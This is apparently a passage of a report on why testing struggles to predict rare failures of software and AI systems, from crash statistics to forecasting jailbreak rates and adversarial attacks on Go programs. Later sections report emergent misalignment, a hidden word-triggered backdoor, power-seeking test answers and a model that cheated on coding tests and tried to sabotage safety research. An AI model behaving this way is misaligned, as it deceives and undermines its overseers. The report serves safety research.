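Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from long use of many switches, so nobody could have had it before the first one went into service. Their argument is about what engineers can know before deployment and leaves open how reliable the system is.

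Testing can also support modest reliability claims. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test that size is often practical.

Faster computers and simulation have made long tests easier to run since 1993. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can show. They add that the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle overlooks one wrong answer in a million, a billion clean runs are weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence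 available, and they reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at some fixed number such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Even so, they consider their basic message valid.

### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars have a less demanding safety target than aircraft, but it is still hard to show that they meet it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

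This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. A count of x rare events has an uncertainty of roughly √x, so the 95% margin is 1.96/√x of the count. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

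More common failures are much easier to measure. Police and other records showed 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match the injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to match the crash rate. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, with 11 crashes, most of them minor.

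Companies have since driven much further. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found that driverless taxis from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, crashed less often per mile than human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to The Drive's *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers*. That is plenty for comparing crash rates but less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for assessing death rates. The evidence also came from cars already in service. Researchers may be unable to calculate crash rates for other companies because firms must report their crashes but not their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

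### Forecasting from near-failures

If testers record how close each run came to failing, they may be able to estimate how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger number of runs. A count of failures leaves this information out, because a car that misses a cyclist by two centimetres is counted the same as one that misses by two metres.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces a chosen harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A query with p = 0.001 will usually not produce the behaviour in a single test, but it is far more likely to do so than one with p = 10⁻¹².

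Their method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
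4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is close to a straight line.

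Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and about 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. Each halving is an equal step on the ψ scale, so extending the line predicts that the halving will continue. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 100, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 10, and the worst of a million about 1 in 3. A model that never came close to failing in the test could therefore be expected to fail in deployment.

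Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment.

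The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make an unsafe model look safe.

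The line had a much larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would exceed a given probability when too few had done so in testing to measure this directly. With 1,000 test queries, its average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment, which can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

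In another experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of background instructions instead of attacks, such as might turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. They asked whether any would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the forecast probability was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the bell curve. But the errors were 14 and 18 points on questions where no test case had pushed the probability of the bad answer above one half, which are the ones a developer would most need to forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do in a real task.

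The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue further but couldn't check it at that scale. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail.

### When the test set lacks a rare kind of input

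*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where these forecasts go wrong. The forecasts depend on two assumptions. The first is that ln S stays nearly straight up to deployment scale. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, so that high scores are more common, the forecast will be too low, and if the tail is lighter, it will be too high. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in deployment.

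This second assumption can fail even when the testers sample fairly. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The highest test scores then all come from ordinary prompts, so the line describes only those. A rare prompt's score may be far above the line.

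Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast's error can be split into a random part, a part due to the curvature of the tail and a part due to missing kinds of input. The random part usually makes the forecast slightly too high, curvature can push it either way, and a missing kind of input can only make it too low. A better formula would not necessarily help, because if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. This is the case for System B, which has 10,000 unrelated failure modes.

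The researchers also tested the method on natural prompts, using messages labeled as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They based the risk score on the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

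Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only about a third of their misuse forecasts. The prompts may explain the difference. One model, following one instruction, wrote their queries for each substance, so a sample of a few hundred probably covered most of the variety. Real users' messages vary more, so a small sample is more likely to miss something.

### Training a model to fail predictably

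Better forecasting formulas can't supply the missing information, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. At each step they fitted the line to the test set, measured how far it missed the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the squared error. They also penalised changes to the model's normal behaviour.

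This procedure could easily make a model worse. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk on ordinary inputs to match the rare ones can correct it. In a trial without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that relied on raising an input's risk score.

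The researchers tried the method in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. A few of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against that model. In a gridworld, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a few of the layouts contained many traps. The risk score was the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected result fell short of the best possible one. The researchers made the dangerous inputs rare enough that the small test sets usually contained none. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts.

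| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the test set | 44 | 96 |
| Inputs in the simulated deployment | 891 | 1,920 |
| Share of dangerous inputs | 0.32% | about 0.15% |
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Training only to reduce risk or improve results | under 6 times | 15 times |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | under 6 times | 6 times |

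These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the error itself about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it a little under four times smaller. In the gridworld, the new method did no better than ordinary training, which aims to improve the agent's results. It did better only when the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, which raised the reduction to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

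The trained models also became safer. In the password game, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct training against leaks. In the gridworld, the worst regret fell to less than a third of its original value.

The results on real prompts were more modest. In the first attempts on toxic WildChat messages, training ruined the model's replies. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible left it answering normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

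The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. They tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input it had trained on. The method also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so it cannot replace the large test. It helps most when a developer can run one large test and then needs many forecasts from small ones. If a kind of attack is missing from the training data as well, the developer has no reason to expect the line to account for it.

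### Failures that nobody scored

For all these forecasts, someone must first choose a failure and decide how to measure it. Jones and colleagues often measured the probability of one exact sentence, and acknowledge that this misses the same instructions in different words. Schwarzer and Niekum's password score looked only at the first word or word fragment of the reply. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from an untrained model, it leaked the password in 388, and in 170 of those the leak came only later in the reply. A forecast based on the first word would have missed these 170, even though this kind of failure was already known. The trained model leaked in none of the replies, which suggests that training had not just moved the leaks later in the reply, where the score couldn't detect them.

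The rule of three requires much more testing but doesn't need a score for each failure mode. If a delivery robot completes 3,000 trips without failing, its owners can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. This limit covers even failures they have never imagined, provided that they would recognise them. A forecast for one of system B's failure modes, however accurate, would cover only a ten-thousandth of its failure rate.

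Testers can make a forecast cover more kinds of failure by scoring results instead of particular mistakes. The gridworld's regret score, for example, rises whether the agent falls into a trap or wanders in circles. A robot's owners could likewise score how close it comes to hitting anything, which would cover collisions with many different causes. From that score they might be able to forecast how near the worst trip in a million will come to a collision, but not whether the robot will hit a cyclist or a shop window. The score would also miss failures in which the robot keeps its distance from everything, such as blocking the door of a fire station.

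## Why good results on training data do not settle behaviour in use

Test scores can fail to predict a system's behaviour when the test lacks a kind of input that later turns up in use. Machine-learning systems are especially prone to this because their makers adjust a program's parameters until its answers fit many examples, rather than writing a rule for each situation. Nobody decides in advance what the resulting model will do with an input unlike those examples. The case for trusting the model rests mostly on its error rate, and that rate depends on the data used to measure it.

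### Training, test and deployment data

Training data are the examples engineers use to adjust the model. Held-out test data usually come from the same source, but engineers set them aside until training is over. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use.

A low error rate on training data may show only that the model can repeat answers it has already seen. A program that stored every training photograph with its label, and guessed the labels of all others, would have a training error of zero and be useless. Large neural networks can also memorise a great deal. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues discuss models that fit every point in their training data. These models all have the same perfect training score, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

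Training data are the weakest of the baselines in Holland Michel's definition of technical predictability, because a model that has memorised its examples will do worse in use than in training even if the world has not changed.

Held-out data avoid this problem because the model has had no chance to memorise them. If the true error rate is e and the engineers test m independent inputs from the same mix as in deployment, the measured rate will be e on average, with a standard error of

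√(e(1 − e)/m)

For an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 test inputs, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues compare a held-out test to a contract under which the measured performance should carry over to future data if those data come from the same distribution as the test data.

Engineers can also make a test set less reliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 100 models that all have a true error rate of 5%, tests them on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps the one with the best score. If the models' errors are independent, the chosen model's measured error rate will be about 4.5% on average. The half-point improvement is due to chance and will disappear in use.

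### A rare slice that becomes common

To see how distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs after training or testing, affects an error rate, divide the inputs into slices, such as dry pavements, wet pavements and snowy ones. If slice s makes up a share wₛ of the inputs and the model is wrong on a share eₛ of that slice, the overall error rate is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

A shift in the mix changes the shares w, so E can change even if the model performs exactly as before on every slice.

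Suppose a delivery robot's vision model is always wrong when snow covers the kerb and wrong 0.05% of the time otherwise. Snow covers the kerb in 0.05% of the test images, so the test error is

0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. The company then sends the robot to a colder town.

| Share of images with a snow-covered kerb | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% |
| 0.05% (the test mix) | 0.1% |
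| 1% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 10.05% |

When 10% of images contain snow, the robot is wrong about 100 times as often as in the test. The test's error rate was correct for the mix of images it used, and a larger test with the same mix would have given about the same rate.

A test set of 10,000 images would contain about five with a snow-covered kerb. The model would make about ten errors, five of them in snow, and an engineer who looked at the ten pictures might well notice the pattern. Five errors out of five are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on more than half of such images. With only 1,000 test images, there is a 61% chance that none shows a snow-covered kerb.

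The engineer also has to think of checking snow as a category. The same five pictures might seem to show a problem with evening light or low contrast. If the team checks thousands of possible subsets of the data, some will show poor results by chance.

Once engineers know a slice's error rate, they can put the expected shares into the formula and predict the new overall rate. This doesn't work for inputs that were missing from the test, because they have no measured error rate. It also fails when the right answer to a familiar input changes. For example, if the town council turns a stretch of pavement into a cycle lane, the robot can no longer safely wait there.

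### Models with the same score that behave differently

Two models can have the same test score for different reasons. Suppose every road worker in a robot's training pictures wears an orange vest and a helmet. One model might learn to identify workers by the vest, and another by the helmet. They will get the same score on held-out pictures from the same source, but in a town where road workers wear helmets without vests, only the second model will recognise them.

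D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. With 20 independent choices like the one between vest and helmet, there would be about a million (2²⁰) such models. Many of the differences between them would never matter in practice, but no one can tell from the test score which ones will.

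In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the parameters' starting values. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of only about 0.1 percentage points. Their scores varied much more on artificially corrupted photographs. All 50 were tested on the same photographs, so the differences came from the models.

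D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in models that look for disease in photographs of the retina. Models that performed about equally well on familiar cameras differed more on a type of camera that was missing from their training data. A hospital using that type of camera could not have told from the test scores which model would suit it.

Underspecification also weakens the evidence from earlier use. If a company retrains its robot's network on the same data and gets the same test score, the new model may still respond differently to vests and helmets. Years of safe driving by the old model don't show that the new one will behave the same way in unusual conditions.

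Engineers can look for such differences by testing models under altered conditions, as the researchers did with the corrupted pictures, but they can test only the conditions they think of.

### Errors close to ordinary inputs

The change in conditions can also be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known for more than a decade that almost invisible changes to a picture can make many image models give wrong answers. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*, examines whether the cause might be geometry rather than a flaw in any particular model.

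A greyscale picture with 10,000 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and so a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Gilmer and colleagues replaced pictures with simpler data, points on two spheres that share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The model has to identify which sphere a point lies on.

Consider the inner sphere in n = 10,000 dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√n, or 0.01, away from zero. Across the sphere, the values of any one coordinate closely follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Now suppose the model is wrong on every point whose first coordinate is greater than some value h. These points form a cap on one side of the sphere. If the cap is to contain 0.1% of the sphere, h must be 3.09 standard deviations above zero:

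h = 3.09/√10,000 ≈ 0.031

Most points have a first coordinate close to zero, so they are on average only about 0.03 away from an error.

No other arrangement of the errors would put them further away. By an older theorem in geometry, among all regions of a given size, a cap is the one with the greatest average distance from a random point on the sphere. If μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

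Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Two random points on the same sphere are much further apart. The squared distance between points x and y is 2 − 2x·y, where x·y is the sum of the products of their coordinates. In many dimensions, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the squared distance is about 2 and the distance is about √2, or 1.41. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the same figure. The distance to the nearest error is about 1/45 of that.

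By contrast, a disc covering 0.1% of the Earth's surface would have a radius of about 400 kilometres, and an average place on Earth would be more than 9,000 kilometres from its edge.

Improving the model increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. Reducing the error rate by a factor of a million, to one in a billion, only doubles the limit on that distance, to about 6.0/√n, or 0.06.

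Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions to tell which of two concentric spheres each point lay on. It made no errors on another 20 million points, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Yet an algorithm that searched for errors from random points on the inner sphere found them at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, although this doesn't prove that there were none.

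In another experiment, a simpler network started with parameters that made no errors and was then trained further. Its average performance, which the training was meant to improve, got better, but its worst-case performance quickly got worse. After 1,000 training steps, the search could find errors again. A developer who watched only the average would have thought the model was improving.

The error rate on random inputs in the example above is still 0.1%. Small random disturbances will also rarely move an input into the cap, because a random step of length 0.03 changes the first coordinate by only about 0.0003. The nearby errors matter mainly if someone searches for them or if conditions happen to push many inputs in a harmful direction.

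Real pictures may not behave like points on a sphere. A sphere is the same in every direction, whereas handwritten digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of a standard collection of digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the other digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of digits therefore allows models whose errors are much further away, and other researchers have made models harder to fool without lowering their test error.

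*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later theoretical account of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. It concludes that the result alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### An opponent who looks for the errors

In a competitive game, the opponent has a reason to search for errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so both players in its training games had its own habits.

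The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass, but during training it could also use KataGo's network to see what KataGo would do in any position. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

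Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained the adversary again. The adversary learned a completely different strategy. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured.

| KataGo's settings | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 100% (1,048 games) |
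| 4,096 positions searched per move, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions searched per move, without the passing rule | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. With more search, KataGo lost less often to the adversary, but the adversary still won most games. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

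KataGo's record accurately reflected its strength against ordinary opponents, most of whom would still lose to it. The ring positions resemble the snow-covered kerbs in the earlier example, except that the opponent chooses how often they occur. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to expose easily found weaknesses, which would leave those that KataGo's own style of play seldom reaches.

The KataGo project later trained the program to defend against the ring attack. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games in one test against the repaired program, and none of 400 in another. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it beat the repaired networks too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites a post titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

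KataGo was also an unusually favourable case. Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear result. A delivery robot's makers have a less complete description of what they want and must allow for far more varied situations.

### Training on one task that changes behaviour on others

A model can also develop unexpected failures when nobody is attacking it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request came with a reply containing code with a security hole that the reply didn't mention.

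The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another language model to score how harmful each answer was and to discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that conflict with human values, 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's answers included claims that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. With a newer model, GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

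A held-out test of programming requests would not have revealed it. The 6,000 examples are consistent with an assistant that is malicious only when it writes code, and with one that is malicious in general. This is another case of underspecification, but here the possible models differ in ordinary conversation, not only under unusual conditions.

Owain Evans, who supervised the project, offers a possible explanation in a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. An assistant that is helpful about everything except programming would have a very strange personality, and the model has probably seen few like it in its original training data. Training may therefore move the model more easily towards a generally bad character. Evans says nobody has a full explanation yet.

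The researchers ran several comparisons to find which part of the data mattered. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training on insecure code largely failed to produce it when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. The replies contained the same code as in the original insecure examples, so the model must also have picked up something from the context, such as the apparent intention to deceive the user.

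Inspecting the training data would not always reveal that a model will become misaligned. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences, with the instruction removed. Many contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but none contained harmful advice. The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

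Format also mattered for the models trained on insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, even in models that had shown no misalignment on the original questions. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so a tester who didn't know the word could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong.

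### How surprising and how robust the effect is

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know about the result and found that they did not expect it. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes his account of the survey in a reply to someone who called the finding unsurprising. It adds that many people who claimed to have expected the result were misremembering what they had believed before. Evans says in the 80,000 Hours interview that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result, and Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted it.

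The survey is better evidence than a claim of surprise made afterwards, because people were asked to predict the result before they saw it. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and the team that ran it had an interest in showing that its discovery was new. The survey shows that a group of specialists missed this failure at the time, but the failure may still have been predictable. Anyone who fine-tunes a model now has reason to check for it.

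Evans describes two later cases at the AI company Anthropic that involved more realistic training. In one, researchers trained a model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed unrelated bad behaviour, and when the researchers used it to help with a real codebase, it tried to sabotage safety research. In the other, Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure dangerous abilities. These models were also somewhat misaligned, which the company had not intended.

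Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of secure and insecure code on 12 openly available models, nearly all of them in two training runs with different random seeds. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned in both runs, while three others did so in one. The first two are among the largest of the 12, which fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that the effect is stronger in more capable models.

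However, a model that shows no consistent misalignment after training on one dataset may still become misaligned after training on another. Llama-3.3-70B showed no consistent effect from insecure code in that study. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the same model on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. The two studies measured misalignment differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large.

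*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found it more fragile than earlier work had suggested. At first, a few good examples seemed to make a misaligned model behave well again almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in reply length in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

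Because the effect is fragile, it is less likely to occur in any particular case but also harder to predict. To judge whether training data is safe, a developer would have to consider the length of the replies as well as their content.

Attempts to prevent the effect have also had side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several of these attempts. Stopping training early removed the misalignment in one model but only hid it in another. Three other methods reduced the overall rate of misalignment, but certain prompts, some of them entirely harmless, could still trigger it. A developer who measured only the overall rate would see an improvement and might miss these triggers.

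*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and that one type of behaviour could change a lot even when the overall rate was low.

Some of the variation may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict, to some extent, how misaligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. But they already knew that fine-tuning could cause misalignment, and they had questions that would reveal it.

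## Whether individual failures can be foreseen

A dispatcher deciding which of a robot's trips to cancel or supervise needs a forecast for each trip as well as the overall failure rate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists three possible sources of forecasts: people, the system itself, and a separate program trained on the system's record.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

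Many AI systems can state their confidence in their own work. Suppose a system does N tasks. For task i, let cᵢ be the system's stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A well-calibrated system succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence. In each bin b, which holds n_b tasks, they compare the average confidence c̄_b with the success rate ȳ_b. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

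ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a system whose confidence always stays between 1% and 2% can still have an AUROC of 1.

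The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

B = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, so exaggeration doesn't pay. If every task in a bin has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms, where ȳ is the overall success rate:

B = Σ (n_b/N)(c̄_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

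The first term of the Brier score penalises poor calibration. The second rewards a system for sorting its tasks into bins with very different success rates. The third depends only on how often the system succeeds, so the score can improve without the system's forecasts getting any better.

### Two agents and 150 checks

Suppose two AI agents each do 1,000 tasks for a company whose staff have time to check 150 of them. Assume for now that the staff notice and correct every failure they look at.

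Agent A succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always states 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the staff choose which tasks to check. If they check 150 at random, they will find about 7 or 8 of the 50 failures.

Agent B succeeds on only 90% of its tasks, but the 150 tasks it flags as doubtful include all 100 failures. The staff check those 150, and no failures are left. The table assumes that B states 100% confidence on the unflagged tasks and 33% on the flagged ones, since it succeeds on 50 of those 150.

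| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Failures left after 150 checks | about 42 | 0 |

In this example, the agent that is better for the company also has the better Brier score, but this is not always the case. If B stated 60% confidence on the flagged tasks and 70% on the others, it would be poorly calibrated and its Brier score would rise to 0.12, two and a half times A's, but the staff would still check the same 150 tasks and find every failure.

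B's advantage also depends on how many checks the staff can make. With no checks, B leaves twice as many failures as A. With 75 checks, A leaves about 46 failures and B leaves 50. B becomes the better choice at about 81 checks.

Some engineers would not count B's flagged tasks as failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system behaves reliably when it notices that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the decision to a person. But by that standard, an agent that handed every task to a person would have a perfect record, so a buyer would also need to know how often an agent hands tasks over.

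### How well agents' confidence predicts their failures

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties in real agents for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

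Each agent attempted each task five times. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agent to review the record of its work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They argue that this is the only practical method for most users of commercial models, who can't see a model's internal calculations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but an overall reliability score combining consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may allow a wider range of failure modes, but they add that other differences between the two benchmarks could also explain the gap.

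Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. On GAIA, then, the agents' confidence matches their overall success rate better than before, but it is no better a guide to which tasks they will fail. One possible reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that a simulated customer's replies on τ-bench may reveal that something has gone wrong, whereas a web page gives no such feedback.

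The study's combined score for predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which can rise without any improvement in foresight. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence gets 0.79. If it improves to 95% and always states 95%, it gets 0.95, although its confidence still doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. The separate figures for discrimination are therefore more useful here, but the published formula gives no credit for ties in confidence. This agent would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so an agent that often repeats the same number may look worse than it is.

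Errors in the tasks can also distort the results. An agent that solves a task and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers found that almost all the agents scored better on predictability on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full set of 50.

#### Consistency and wording

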